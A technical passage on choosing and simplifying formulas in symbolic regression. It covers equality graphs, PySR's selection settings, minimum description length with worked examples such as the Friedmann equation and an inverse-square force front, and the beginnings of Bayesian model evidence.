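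Programs search for shorter forms of a formula using a limited set of algebraic rules. If a program replaces the old form each time it applies a rule, the order of the rules matters, because an early change can block a better one later. An equality graph avoids this problem by keeping the old form alongside the new one. It groups expressions that the rules have shown to be equal, and each operator takes these groups as its arguments instead of particular expressions.

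If the order of a sum or product doesn't matter, the formula (a + b) × (c + d) has eight versions, because each of the two sums and the product can be written in two ways. Writing the versions out separately takes eight trees of seven nodes each, or 56 nodes. The equality graph represents all eight with only ten nodes: four for the variables, four for the sums and two for the product. The saving grows quickly with more terms and more rules.

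To find the version with the fewest nodes, the program works upwards from the variables and constants and keeps the smallest form in each group. For example, if the graph contains both x × y + x × z and x × (y + z), it selects the factorised version, which has five nodes instead of seven. Weighting the nodes differently can change the choice. The forms x + x and 2 × x tie at three nodes, but x + x is simpler if each constant counts as two nodes.

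The result is the shortest form in the graph, which may not be the shortest that exists. The program can find only forms that its rules lead to, and it usually has to stop early because the graph can keep growing. The rules also need to be chosen carefully, because replacing x / x with 1, for instance, is not valid at x = 0.

### Shortening a formula by changing it slightly

Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, train a network whose units are adjustable formulas, so the trained network can be written exactly as one long formula. Their program trains several versions, chooses one and then tries to shorten its formula. It uses algebraic simplification, which leaves the function unchanged, but also allows changes that alter the function slightly.

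Suppose that the data come from 2 sin(x₁) × x₂ + 1. One type of unit in the network is a ratio of polynomials, which can approximate a sine but cannot equal it. The program shortens the formula as follows:

1. It replaces the ratio with A sin(z) + γz + d, where z is the unit's input and A, γ and d are constants. The sine comes from a library of common functions.
2. It adjusts all the constants in the formula again.
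3. It accepts the change if the error stays within a fixed limit and the formula has fewer operations or fewer constants, with no increase in either.
4. It deletes terms that have become negligible, here γz and d, which leaves the original formula.

Other changes merge terms that depend on the same combination of inputs, or swap one library function for another. The program measures the error on data reserved for choosing formulas. The limit on this error is 10% above the long formula's error or 0.00001, whichever is larger. The limit stays fixed, so a series of small changes cannot make the formula much worse than it allows. But if the long formula's error is much smaller than 0.00001, the error can grow many times over.

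Gao and colleagues applied this procedure to 138 formulas trained on synthetic data. The median formula shrank from 23 operations and 107 constants to 7 operations and 10 constants. The library contained the functions used to generate the data in 104 cases, and the program recovered the original formula in 96 of those.

The test suited the library well. For example, one family of targets had the denominator 1 + cv², and the library included 1/(1 + (az + b)²). In the other 34 cases, the targets used functions missing from the library, and the program returned only approximations. Their errors were at most 7 × 10⁻⁷, so the fit alone didn't show that the formulas had the wrong form.

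The program makes one change at a time and keeps each change that meets the conditions, without checking whether another sequence would lead to a shorter formula. It also tries library functions in a fixed order of preference, starting with constants and straight lines. Gao and colleagues report that the procedure is sensitive to the last digits of its inputs, and that changing the order of the steps can produce a different formula.

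## Picking one formula from the accuracy–complexity front

Desmond explains that a Pareto front doesn't show how much accuracy a formula must gain to justify extra complexity. Anyone who wants to report a single formula has to decide this with a rule or by judgement.

### Limits on error or complexity

One rule is to take the formula with the lowest error, which is always the most complex one on the front. A longer search or a higher size limit can therefore change the result. Desmond gives the extreme example of a polynomial of degree N − 1, which can pass exactly through N data points and still extrapolate very badly. The rule makes more sense when nobody needs to understand the formula, for example when it only has to replace a slower model.

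Another rule is to set a limit on complexity and take the most accurate formula within it. PySR applies such a limit to the whole search, 30 by default. In the invented example with a mass m and a distance r, the front consisted of 0.8, m / r, m / (r × r) and a nine-node formula, with errors of 0.50, 0.20, 0.040 and 0.038. With a limit of five nodes, the rule selects m / (r × r). If the same formula is written with a reciprocal instead of division, it has six nodes and exceeds the limit.

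Users can also combine the two limits. In an example from PySR's documentation, the search stops as soon as it finds a formula with an error below 0.000001 and a complexity below 10.

A third approach is to choose the simplest formula whose error is within a small margin of the lowest on the front. In *PRISM-UDE*, Balamurali, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to correct a physical model of a transistor, distilled the correction into formulas, and required an error less than 5% above the lowest. The simplest formula to qualify had complexity 15 and an error 3.65% above the lowest. A formula of complexity 11 failed because its error was 16.3% above the lowest.

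Balamurali and colleagues preferred this rule to a fixed penalty for each unit of complexity, because the effect of a fixed penalty depends on the scale of the errors. Suppose the errors in the invented example are mean squared errors, and each node adds a penalty of 0.01. The total is lowest for m / (r × r), at 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. In units ten times larger, every squared error is 100 times smaller. With the same penalty, the total is then lowest for the constant, at 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015. A tolerance of 5% gives the same result in any units, but 5% is still a choice. A tolerance of 20% would have admitted the transistor formula of complexity 11.

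### Error on held-out queries

A user can judge the formulas by their error on data not used in the search. Desmond describes one version, in which the user looks for the complexity at which the test error becomes significantly worse than the training error, a sign of overfitting.

PySR has no built-in setting for selecting a formula by its performance on test data, but this takes only a few lines of code. In the online discussion *How to select candidate equations using performance of test data more efficiently?* (2024), a user complained that selecting formulas by hand took too long. Cranmer replied with code that calculates any chosen measure on test data for every formula in the list and selects the best one.

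Test data are easy to obtain in distillation by running the network on new inputs. But the network's outputs contain no noise, so making a formula more complex may keep lowering its test error. For example, a term that reproduces a systematic error of the network lowers both the training error and the test error. Testing on new inputs of the same kind can therefore reveal that a formula is inaccurate between the original inputs, but not that it copies the network's mistakes. Measuring the error against true values could reveal copied mistakes, but it would favour formulas that describe the data over formulas that describe the network.

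### The bend in the curve

On a plot of error against complexity, the error often falls steeply at first and then levels off. Many people choose the formula at the bend, beyond which added complexity reduces the error only slightly. In the invented example, the bend is at m / (r × r).

PySR has a score that turns a similar idea into a number:

score_j = −ln(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (complexity_j − complexity_{j−1})

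The loss is the error that the search minimises, by default the mean squared error. Formula j is the one being scored, and formula j − 1 is the next simpler one on the front. The score for m / (r × r) is −ln(0.040 / 0.20) / (5 − 3) = 0.805, so each of the two extra nodes cut the loss by 55% on average. The score is 0.458 for m / r and only 0.013 for the nine-node formula, so m / (r × r) has the highest score.

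Because the score uses the ratio of two losses, changing the units of the output doesn't affect it. However, a formula's score also depends on the formula before it on the front. Suppose the search also finds a formula with four nodes and an error of 0.05. The score of m / (r × r) drops from 0.805 to 0.223, although its error hasn't changed. The new formula scores 1.386 and becomes the choice.

The score also depends on how far apart the formulas are in complexity. Squaring every complexity would leave the front unchanged but could change which formula has the highest score. A rule such as "the simplest formula within 5% of the lowest error" uses complexity only to rank the formulas.

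The logarithm creates difficulties when losses are very small. A drop from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴ raises the score twice as much as a drop from 1 to 0.01 over the same number of nodes, even if neither of the tiny errors matters in practice. A formula with a loss of exactly zero has an infinite score. PySR gives the simplest formula a score of zero because no formula comes before it on the front. Every later formula has a positive score, so the simplest formula can have the highest score only if it is the only one. If a network component outputs a constant plus tiny ripples, the rule will still select a formula for the ripples if the search finds one.

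### PySR's three settings

The introductory page PySR's *Features and Options* describes the default selection rule only as a combination of accuracy and complexity. The API Reference, which lists every setting, gives the details:

| Setting | Formula selected |
|---|---|
| "accuracy" | The one with the lowest loss |
| "score" | The one with the highest score |
| "best" (default) | The one with the highest score among those whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest |

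Users can switch between these settings after the search has finished, since the settings only affect which formula PySR selects from the list. According to the forum thread *SymbolicRegression*, the Julia version also lets users write their own selection function, which receives the losses, scores and complexities and returns the chosen formula.

The cut-off in "best" prevents a large early improvement from deciding the matter alone. The example on PySR's home page uses data from 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The search finds a ten-node formula with a loss of zero, which all three settings select. Now suppose the search had stopped at eight nodes. The list would have been:

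| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.354 | 0 |
| x₀ × x₀ | 3 | 3.437 | 1.256 |
| x₀ × x₀ − 0.28 | 5 | 3.358 | 0.012 |
| x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.368 | 0.898 |
| x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃) × 2.46 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.857 |

The "score" setting would select x₀ × x₀, which has no cosine and a loss 14 times the lowest. The other two settings would select the eight-node formula, the only one that meets the "best" cut-off of 1.5 × 0.246 = 0.37.

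Which formulas pass the cut-off can depend on whether the user measures mean squared error or root-mean-square error. Taking the square root of every loss halves all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. But a mean squared error 1.5 times the lowest corresponds to a root-mean-square error 1.22 times the lowest, so a cut-off of 1.5 is stricter when applied to mean squared error.

Some published descriptions of how PySR chooses a formula omit the cut-off. Tan and colleagues say it picks the formula with the highest score, as do Cox, Grundler and Li (2026) in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, which fits formulas to simulated collisions between atomic nuclei. A reader who follows either description could select a different formula from the one PySR returns.

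### A front from an inverse-square force

The rules can pick different formulas from a real front. One such front is the eleven formulas that Tan and colleagues list for their inverse-square network, whose messages they reduced to two numbers during training. The table shows the five most complex, omitting constant factors and an added constant of 0.08. Here m₂ is the mass of the other particle, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical components of the distance r.

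| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score | Score if a constant counts as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 14 | m₂Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.354 | 0.236 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

All five formulas contain the inverse-square law, because Δx / r gives only a direction, which leaves a factor of 1/r². They differ in how they treat the mass and mix the horizontal and vertical parts.

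The formula of complexity 18 has the highest score, −ln(0.0128 / 0.0260) / (18 − 16) = 0.354. It is also the choice under "best", since only the formulas of complexity 18 and 20 have losses within the cut-off of 1.5 × 0.0125 = 0.01875. The 5% rule for the transistor would select it too, because the formula's loss is 2.4% above the lowest.

Choosing the lowest error gives the formula of complexity 20 instead, which adds 0.06 to the mass. This lowers the loss by only 2.3%, and under this formula a particle without mass would still exert a force. A complexity limit of 15 would give m₂Δx / r³, which leaves out the vertical part.

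The two highest scores are close. The formula at complexity 16 would have had the highest score if its loss had been 0.0256 instead of 0.0260. It also has the highest score if the score uses differences in loss instead of differences in the logarithm of the loss. The loss falls by 0.0253 from complexity 14 to 16 and by 0.0132 from 16 to 18. PySR offers this version mainly for losses that can be negative, where a logarithm would not work.

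Changing the complexity assigned to a constant can also reverse the order. Tan and colleagues used PySR's default of 1 per constant in this search, but another example in PySR's documentation uses 2 to discourage constants. That setting adds 1 to a formula's complexity for every constant it contains.

1. The formulas of complexity 14 and 16 have two constants each: a constant factor and the added 0.08. Their complexities become 16 and 18, and the step between them remains 2.
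2. The next formula appears to have three constants. The printed version has only 16 nodes despite its stated complexity of 18, so a constant factor was probably lost in printing. With that factor, the 0.59 and the 0.08, its complexity becomes 21.
3. The step up to this formula is now 3 instead of 2, and its score falls from 0.354 to 0.709 / 3 = 0.236.
4. The highest score is now 0.340, which belongs to the formula with Δx + Δy.

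The "score" setting would therefore switch to Δx + Δy, but the "best" setting would not, because that formula's loss is 2.08 times the lowest, which exceeds the cut-off. If the user took the square root of all the losses, the ratio would fall to 1.44 and "best" would switch as well.

This calculation re-scores a fixed list of formulas. A new search that gave each constant a complexity of 2 could return different candidates, because complexity also affects which formulas the search keeps as it runs.

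How much the choice matters depends on what the formula is for. Someone looking for the force law could use either Δx + Δy or Δx + 0.59Δy, since both formulas make the message proportional to m₂ and to 1/r². The two mixes of Δx and Δy correspond to directions about 45 and 31 degrees from the horizontal, but as with the spring formulas, the mix has no physical meaning. Someone describing the network itself has a reason to prefer 0.59, because it halves the loss.

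Testing whether the extra 0.06 belongs in the formula is easier than deciding by a selection rule. The term increases the mass factor by 6% for a mass of 1, but makes it seven times as large for a mass of 0.01. Querying the network with light particles would show whether the message contains such a term, provided the training data included particles that light.

### Choosing by rule or by judgement

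Desmond objects that the usual ways of choosing a formula from the front have no rigorous justification and can radically change the result. These include choosing by eye, fixing a complexity, comparing training and test errors, and combining accuracy and complexity in a score. He compares PySR's score to inventing a trade-off between fit and the number of parameters while ignoring Bayesian evidence, a standard measure that already penalises unnecessary parameters. He prefers to rank the formulas by description length, which measures accuracy and complexity in the same unit.

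The inverse-square front supports part of this objection. Nothing about the network or the physics determines whether a constant should count as 1 or 2, yet this choice can change which formula scores highest. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a formula is correct. In three of the four arithmetic tasks that Tan and colleagues gave a language model, the correct formula was on the front but was not selected.

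A defence of the front is that it leaves the decision open to people who know the subject. Cox and colleagues used it this way. They wanted formulas that relate the properties of nuclear matter to how protons fly out of a collision. They ran PySR 25 times and recorded both the most accurate formula and PySR's "best" formula from each run. They then selected formulas using several criteria:

- They looked for high accuracy and preferred the simpler formula when accuracy was similar.
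- They rejected any formula with a singularity, such as a division by zero, within the range of the data.
- If formulas of similar accuracy and complexity had noticeably different shapes, they chose the one closest to a neural network trained on the same data.
- If candidates were still tied, they preferred formulas that appeared more consistently across runs.

Checking for singularities made a difference because some of the formulas with the lowest errors were noticeably more accurate than the alternatives but had singularities within the range of the data. A rule that uses only average error and complexity can miss these singularities, since a formula can fit all the data points and still go to infinity between two of them.

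Cox and colleagues also show how choosing a formula by its score can leave out a relevant variable. In one dataset, they wanted to infer a property of nuclear matter from two measurements of the protons' motion, but the selected formula used only one. The two measurements were strongly correlated, so adding the other probably improved the fit too little to justify the extra complexity. Someone who saw only this formula might wrongly conclude that the missing measurement had no connection to the property.

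Experts who choose by judgement may pick the formula they expected to find. Desmond says an advantage of symbolic regression is that the user doesn't have to choose the form of the equation, which removes a source of confirmation bias. Choosing by hand from a list of eleven formulas brings some of that bias back. A physicist who knows the inverse-square law can easily dismiss the extra 0.06, but if the law were unknown, the same term might look like a discovery.

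Publishing the whole front makes either kind of choice easier to check, especially alongside the method for counting complexity and the selection rule. Tan and colleagues published all eleven formulas, their losses and the complexity settings, so readers can apply a different rule without repeating the search.

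## Ranking formulas by description length

Each rule in the previous section requires someone to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures both accuracy and complexity as amounts of information. It ranks each formula by the length of the shortest message that can convey the data using that formula. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, lists the principle among the methods for choosing a formula.

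### A message in two parts

Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the outputs. The sender could transmit every output in full. Alternatively, the sender could transmit a formula and then the errors, the amounts by which the outputs differ from the formula's values. The receiver evaluates the formula at each input, adds the errors and recovers the outputs. If D is the data, H is the formula and L stands for length, the message has the length

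L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H).

The first part states the formula and the second part states the errors that remain.

The best code uses −log₂ p bits for something with probability p, so more likely things get shorter codes. For example, naming one of eight equally likely symbols takes three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. If the natural logarithm, ln, is used instead of log₂, the length is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

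Bartlett and colleagues describe two extremes. A formula that fits perfectly leaves no errors to send, but it is probably very long. An empty hypothesis takes no space but requires sending all the data. The shortest message usually comes from a formula between these extremes. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) points out that the most probable formula gives the shortest message if the code lengths match the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis.

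### Bit counts in AI Feynman 2.0

A program needs a definite rule for the length of each part. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, use simple approximations:

| Item in the message | Bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number of size m | log₂(1 + m) | 2 takes 1.6 bits |
| Fraction of size m/n | log₂((1 + m) × n) | 1/2 takes 2 bits |
| Real number r | ½ log₂(1 + (r/ε)²), where ε = 2⁻³⁰ | 0.5 takes 29 bits |
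| k symbols of n different kinds | k log₂ n | 6 symbols of 4 kinds take 12 bits |

In their example, the kinetic energy formula m × v × v / 2 has six symbols of four kinds (m, v, × and /), which take 12 bits. The number 2 takes another 1.6 bits, for a total of 13.6.

The program treats errors as real numbers, with the precision set by a constant ε of about one billionth. An error of 0.01 takes 23.4 bits to describe, an error of 0.001 takes 20.0 bits, and an error far below ε takes almost none. Making an error ten times larger multiplies its square by 100 but adds only 3.3 bits, so a few extreme data points affect the average number of bits less than they affect mean squared error. Udrescu and colleagues fitted a curve with two constants, both equal to 1, to data with outliers. Minimising the squared error gave 0.89 and 1.056, while minimising the average number of error bits gave the correct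 values.

Udrescu and colleagues keep the two parts separate. They average the error bits over the data points and plot the result against the bits in the formula, which gives another Pareto front. The number of data points therefore doesn't affect the trade-off, but somebody still has to choose a formula from the front. Udrescu and colleagues suggest looking at its corners. In data on kinetic energy, the corners were Einstein's formula and the classical approximation mv²/2.

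Real constants take many bits to state because their precision is fixed. One half takes 29 bits as a real number but only 2 as a fraction, so the program tries rounding constants to zero, whole numbers and fractions. Bartlett and colleagues object that the choice of ε is essentially arbitrary and penalises real constants too heavily. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) also uses a fixed precision for every constant.

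### The formula of Exhaustive Symbolic Regression

Bartlett and colleagues let the data determine the precision of each constant. Their description length, in nats, is

L(D) = −ln 𝓛 + k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ + Σ (ln |θᵢ| + ½ ln Iᵢ − ½ ln 3).

The terms have the following meanings:

- **Errors:** 𝓛 is the likelihood, the probability of the data according to the formula with its best-fitting constants. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a known uncertainty σ, an error e adds e²/(2σ²) nats, apart from an amount that is the same for every formula.
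- **Structure:** k is the node count and n is the number of different symbols. There are nᵏ ways to fill k nodes with n symbols, and ln nᵏ = k ln n.
- **Whole numbers:** each cⱼ is a whole number that appears when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 in 2x, which replaces x + x.
- **Constants:** each θᵢ is a constant that the program fitted to the data, and Iᵢ is its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value.

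The last term comes from choosing how finely to round each constant. Fine rounding makes the constant longer to state, while coarse rounding makes the errors larger. The best compromise for a single constant θ follows in five steps:

1. The sender rounds θ to the nearest multiple of a step Δ. Stating the number of steps takes ln(|θ|/Δ) nats, and stating the sign takes another ln 2.
2. The rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so its square is Δ²/12 on average.
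3. Moving the constant by a small distance d from its best value lengthens the error part by about ½Id². Rounding therefore adds IΔ²/24 on average.
4. The terms that depend on Δ are IΔ²/24 − ln Δ. Their derivative is IΔ/12 − 1/Δ, which is zero when Δ = √(12/I).
5. Putting this Δ into step 1 gives ln |θ| + ½ ln I − ½ ln 12 + ln 2, which equals ln |θ| + ½ ln I − ½ ln 3.

Suppose the formula is a constant, y = θ, and its best value is 2 after 100 measurements with an uncertainty of 0.5 each. The Fisher information is 100/0.5² = 400, so the sender rounds to steps of 0.17 and the constant takes 3.1 nats to encode. With 10,000 measurements, the steps shrink to 0.017 and the constant takes 5.4 nats, only 2.3 more. If a constant is smaller than its own rounding step, Bartlett and colleagues set it to zero and recalculate.

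Even at the best precision, rounding lengthens the error part by half a nat per constant on average. The formula above leaves this out, but *Priors For Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023) gives a later version that includes it.

Changing the units of the output adds the same amount to every formula's description length, so it doesn't affect the ranking, whereas it can under a fixed penalty per node. But description length doesn't break every tie. The structures of θx and x/θ take the same number of nats to describe, and so do their constants, because a given percentage change in θ has the same effect on both formulas.

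### Why the operator set matters

Desmond notes that the structure term depends on the available operators. If tangent is one of them, the structure of tan x takes 2 ln 2 = 1.4 nats. Without tangent, the same function has to be written as sin x / cos x, whose structure takes 5 ln 4 = 6.9 nats.

There is also more than one way to count the symbols. In their results, Bartlett and colleagues count only those that occur in the formula, which assumes that the receiver already knows which symbols to expect. They acknowledge that telling the receiver would take extra information. Counting every symbol available to the search avoids this assumption, but then adding operators that no formula uses changes the scores. Going from 8 symbols to 16 adds 0.7 nats per node, which penalizes longer formulas more.

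The structure term also does not depend on how the symbols are arranged. It is 6.9 nats for both the sum sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and the nested formula sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)). Bartlett and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for the order of nonlinearity where smoothness matters.

### A test on the expansion of the universe

Bartlett and colleagues tested their method on the universe's expansion rate, H. According to the Friedmann equation of standard cosmology, H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³. Here x is 1 plus the redshift z, which measures how much the expansion has stretched light on its way to us. The constant θ₀ represents dark energy, and the other term represents matter, which was denser in the past.

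They used two datasets. One contains 32 measurements from cosmic chronometers, old populations of stars whose ages serve as clocks. The other contains 1,590 supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance. The program fitted every formula with up to ten nodes to each dataset. This table compares the best formulas with the Friedmann equation, with all lengths in nats:

| Data | Formula for H² | Nodes | Errors | Structure | Constants | Total |
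|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronometers | θ₀x² | 5 | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| Chronometers | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 9 | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |
| Supernovae | θ₀xˣ | 5 | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| Supernovae | θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 9 | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |

The best formulas have shorter description lengths than the Friedmann equation, by 7.12 nats on the chronometers and 4.91 nats on the supernovae. The Friedmann equation fits both datasets better, but it takes about 8 or 9 more nats to state, which outweighs the better fit.

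Desmond gives the Friedmann equation a complexity of 7, which is correct if x³ is written as a power with the whole number 3 as its exponent. The search had no whole numbers among its symbols, so it built x³ as x × x × x, which brings the total to nine nodes. The seven-node version has only a slightly shorter description, which moves the equation from 39th to 38th place on the chronometer data and from 37th to 34th on the supernova data.

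These results don't refute the Friedmann equation. On the supernovae, the winning formula closely imitates it. For small z,

xˣ = 1 + z + z² + ½z³ + …

The Friedmann equation, divided by its value today, is 1 + 3Ωz + 3Ωz² + Ωz³, where Ω is matter's share of the universe's energy today. Other observations put Ω at about 0.315, which is close enough to one third that the two formulas nearly agree up to the z² term. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that the agreement may be a coincidence. Most of the data lie below z = 1, where almost all of the 150 best formulas look the same.

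The formula θ₀x² doesn't have the same expansion, but the chronometers are too imprecise to rule it out. With the fitted constants, its values for H stay within about 10% of the Friedmann equation's between z = 0 and z = 2, while the measurements have an average uncertainty of about 20%.

Bartlett and colleagues also checked whether their method could have found the Friedmann equation if it were true. They simulated chronometer measurements from the equation and ranked the formulas again. With uncertainties of 20%, the equation ranked first only when there were about 1,000 measurements or more. Halving the uncertainty reduced this to a few hundred, and with uncertainties of 5% or less, ten measurements were enough. With the 32 real measurements and their 20% uncertainties, we should therefore expect a simpler formula to rank first even if the Friedmann equation is exactly right.

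Ranking by description length therefore finds the formula that describes a particular dataset most concisely, which need not be the formula that generated it. The generating formula may not even be on the Pareto front. Bartlett and colleagues also fitted a more general Friedmann equation, in which the exponent is free instead of fixed at 3. Ranked by fit alone, this general equation came 829th on the chronometer data and 202nd on the supernova data.

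### The number of queries

As measurements accumulate, the errors take up a larger share of the message and the formula's structure a smaller one, so a more complex formula can have the shortest total description. When the measurements are noisy, this stops once a formula has the right form, because an extra constant can then only fit noise. Under the usual statistical assumptions, fitting that noise shortens the description of the errors by about half a nat on average, however many measurements there are, and stating the constant usually takes more than that.

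A network's outputs contain no noise, so a term that reproduces part of the difference between the network and a formula keeps saving nats as the number of queries, N, grows. A term that saves 0.01 nats per query saves 1 nat over 100 queries and 10,000 nats over a million. The number of nats needed to state the term grows only with the logarithm of N. Since the experimenter chooses N, and running a network usually takes little compute, almost any term that improves the fit can shorten the total description if N is large enough.

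Without noise, there is also no measurement uncertainty to put into the likelihood. For this reason, Bartlett and colleagues compared formulas by mean squared error when they tested their search on noise-free data. Cosmologists have the same difficulty with symbolic emulators, which are formulas that stand in for slow calculations. *A precise symbolic emulator of the linear matter power spectrum* (2023) uses heuristics to choose its formulas because the data contain no noise. *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology* (2025) reports a manual inspection of every formula on the front.

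One can still calculate a description length by treating the formula's errors as if they were Gaussian noise and estimating the variance from those errors. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis* estimates the variance in a similar way, on held-out data. If the variance equals the mean squared error, the error part of the description length is (N/2) ln(mean squared error) plus a constant shared by all formulas. Reducing the mean squared error from E₁ to E₂ therefore shortens the description by (N/2) ln(E₁/E₂) nats.

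The inverse-square front of Tan and colleagues shows how much N matters. Going from complexity 18 to 20 adds 0.06 to the mass and lowers the loss from 0.0128 to 0.0125. They didn't calculate description lengths, so the following calculation is new. It uses their published figures and treats the loss as mean squared error.

1. They used 5,000 queries, so the longer formula saves 2,500 × ln(0.0128/0.0125) = 59 nats on the errors.
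2. The longer formula has two more nodes, a plus sign and a constant. The search had 14 symbols: six operators, seven variables and one for constants. The extra structure takes 2 ln 14 = 5.3 nats.
3. The new constant takes ½ ln(Iθ²) − ½ ln 3 nats. Setting it to zero would give back the shorter formula and lengthen the error part by about ½Iθ², so ½Iθ² is about 59 and the constant takes about 1.8 nats. This ignores any readjustment of the other constants.
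4. The longer formula costs about 7 nats more to state and saves 59, so it wins by about 52 nats.

With fewer queries, the result can be different:

| Queries | Saved on errors (nats) | Added to the formula (nats) | Shorter message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 5.2 | Complexity 18 |
| 500 | 5.9 | 6.0 | Almost a tie |
| 5,000 | 59 | 7.1 | Complexity 20 |
| 50,000 | 593 | 8.3 | Complexity 20 |

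The preferred formula changes at around 500 queries, although the network and both formulas stay the same. More generally, an extra operator and constant are worth including once they save about 6 nats. With 5,000 queries, they need to reduce the loss by only about 0.24%, and with a million queries, by only 0.0012%.

The published losses have only four decimal places, so the saving at 5,000 queries could be from about 40 to 79 nats. It also isn't clear which loss the search used. PySR uses mean squared error by default, and Tan and colleagues give it as an example of a loss, but they describe PySR's score using mean absolute error. If the losses are absolute errors and the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which suits that measure, the saving doubles to about 119 nats and the preferred formula changes near 250 queries.

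The number of queries at which the longer formula starts to rank first also depends on the coding rules. It is about 400 if only the eight kinds of symbol that occur in the two formulas are counted. Under AI Feynman 2.0's fixed-precision rules, the constant 0.06 takes 25.9 bits and the two nodes take 7.6 bits. If every error shrinks in the same proportion, the longer formula saves about 0.017 bits per query, so it ranks first only after nearly 2,000 queries. None of these changes would make the shorter formula rank first at 5,000 queries.

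The calculation probably overstates the evidence from each query. The Gaussian code treats the errors as independent, but where the network and the formula are both smooth, neighbouring inputs have similar errors. A better code would shorten the message by using each error to predict the next. Ten thousand queries packed closely together may provide little more information than a hundred spread over the same range.

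### Possible remedies

With a fixed uncertainty σ instead of an estimated one, the saving becomes N × (E₁ − E₂)/(2σ²), which still grows in proportion to the number of queries, N. Adding artificial noise to the network's outputs wouldn't remove this dependence either.

A tolerance on the average error removes the dependence on the number of queries, apart from random variation in a small query set. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) applies a tolerance of 10% above the lowest loss to formulas fitted to an emulator of the absorption patterns in light from distant quasars. On the inverse-square front, this tolerance selects the formula of complexity 18, as does the 5% rule for the transistor. The selection would be the same with 500 queries or 50,000, as long as the search returned the same formulas with the same average losses.

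However, a relative tolerance depends on the best formula the search finds. On one front in the emulator study, the loss falls from 31.7 for a single node to 0.0024 for twenty nodes. A formula with a loss of 0.003 would fail the 10% rule, even though its loss is more than 99.99% lower than the single-node formula's. If a search finds a formula with zero loss, every approximation fails.

A fixed limit on the error avoids this, but someone has to justify the limit. On the inverse-square front, the simplest formula with a loss below 0.02 has complexity 18, but raising the limit to 0.03 allows one with complexity 16. Someone who wants a law of nature could base the limit on the network's own error against the true values, since there is little point in matching the network more closely than the network matches the data. For a component, this means replacing it with each formula in turn and checking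 whether the network's final predictions get worse. Someone who wants to describe the network itself has no such limit, because the formula should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

Researchers could also keep description length and report how many queries it takes for each change to a formula to become worthwhile. By the same calculation as above, replacing Δx + Δy with Δx + 0.59Δy is worthwhile after roughly 20 queries, while adding 0.06 to the mass is worthwhile only after about 500. The fit therefore supports the first change much more strongly than the second, and this comparison doesn't depend on how many queries Tan and colleagues used.

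If the network was trained on measurements with known uncertainties, a researcher can instead calculate the description length on those measurements. The likelihood then has a clear meaning, and the number of data points is fixed. But this ranks the formulas as descriptions of the measurements, not of the network.

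## Bayesian evidence and prior beliefs about formulas

Description length charges a formula for every node, which amounts to a belief that short formulas are more plausible before anyone looks at the data. Bayesian model comparison states such beliefs openly. For a formula f and data D, Bayes' theorem gives

P(f|D) = P(f) × Z(D|f) / P(D).

The posterior probability of a formula, P(f|D), is proportional to P(f) × Z(D|f). The function prior, P(f), is the probability of the formula's structure before any data are seen. The model evidence, Z(D|f), is the probability of the data under the formula, averaged over the prior distribution of the formula's constants. P(D) is the same for every formula, so it can be left out of comparisons.

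### Averaging over the constants

If θ stands for a formula's constants, the evidence is

Z(D|f) = ∫ P(D|f, θ) P(θ|f) dθ.

The average includes values of θ that fit badly as well as those that fit well. In the earlier example of 100 measurements with an uncertainty of 0.5 each, suppose we compare the formula y = θ with y = 2, which has no constant to fit. Suppose also that every θ between −10 and 10 is equally likely beforehand. The likelihood of y = θ is high only near the best value, where it forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its average over the range of width 20 is 0.05 × √(2π) / 20 of its peak, or about 1/160.

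The formula y = 2 has no free constant to average over, so its evidence equals its likelihood. The formula y = θ has more evidence only if its best fit makes the data at least 160 times as probable as y = 2 does. Averaging over θ lowers its log evidence by ln 160 ≈ 5.1 nats relative to its best-fit log likelihood.

### The Laplace approximation and the Bayesian information criterion

For most formulas, nobody can solve this integral exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces the function under the integral with a bell curve. For one constant, it works as follows:

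1. Let h(θ) = ln [P(D|f, θ) P(θ|f)], and let θ̂ be the value where h is highest.
2. Near θ̂, h(θ) ≈ h(θ̂) − ½I(θ − θ̂)², where I measures how sharply h falls on either side. With a flat prior, I is the Fisher information.
3. The area under the resulting bell curve is Z ≈ exp(h(θ̂)) × √(2π/I).
4. Taking logarithms gives ln Z ≈ ln 𝓛 + ln P(θ̂|f) + ½ ln 2π − ½ ln I, where 𝓛 is the likelihood at θ̂.

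With p constants, I becomes a matrix, and the last two terms become (p/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det I.

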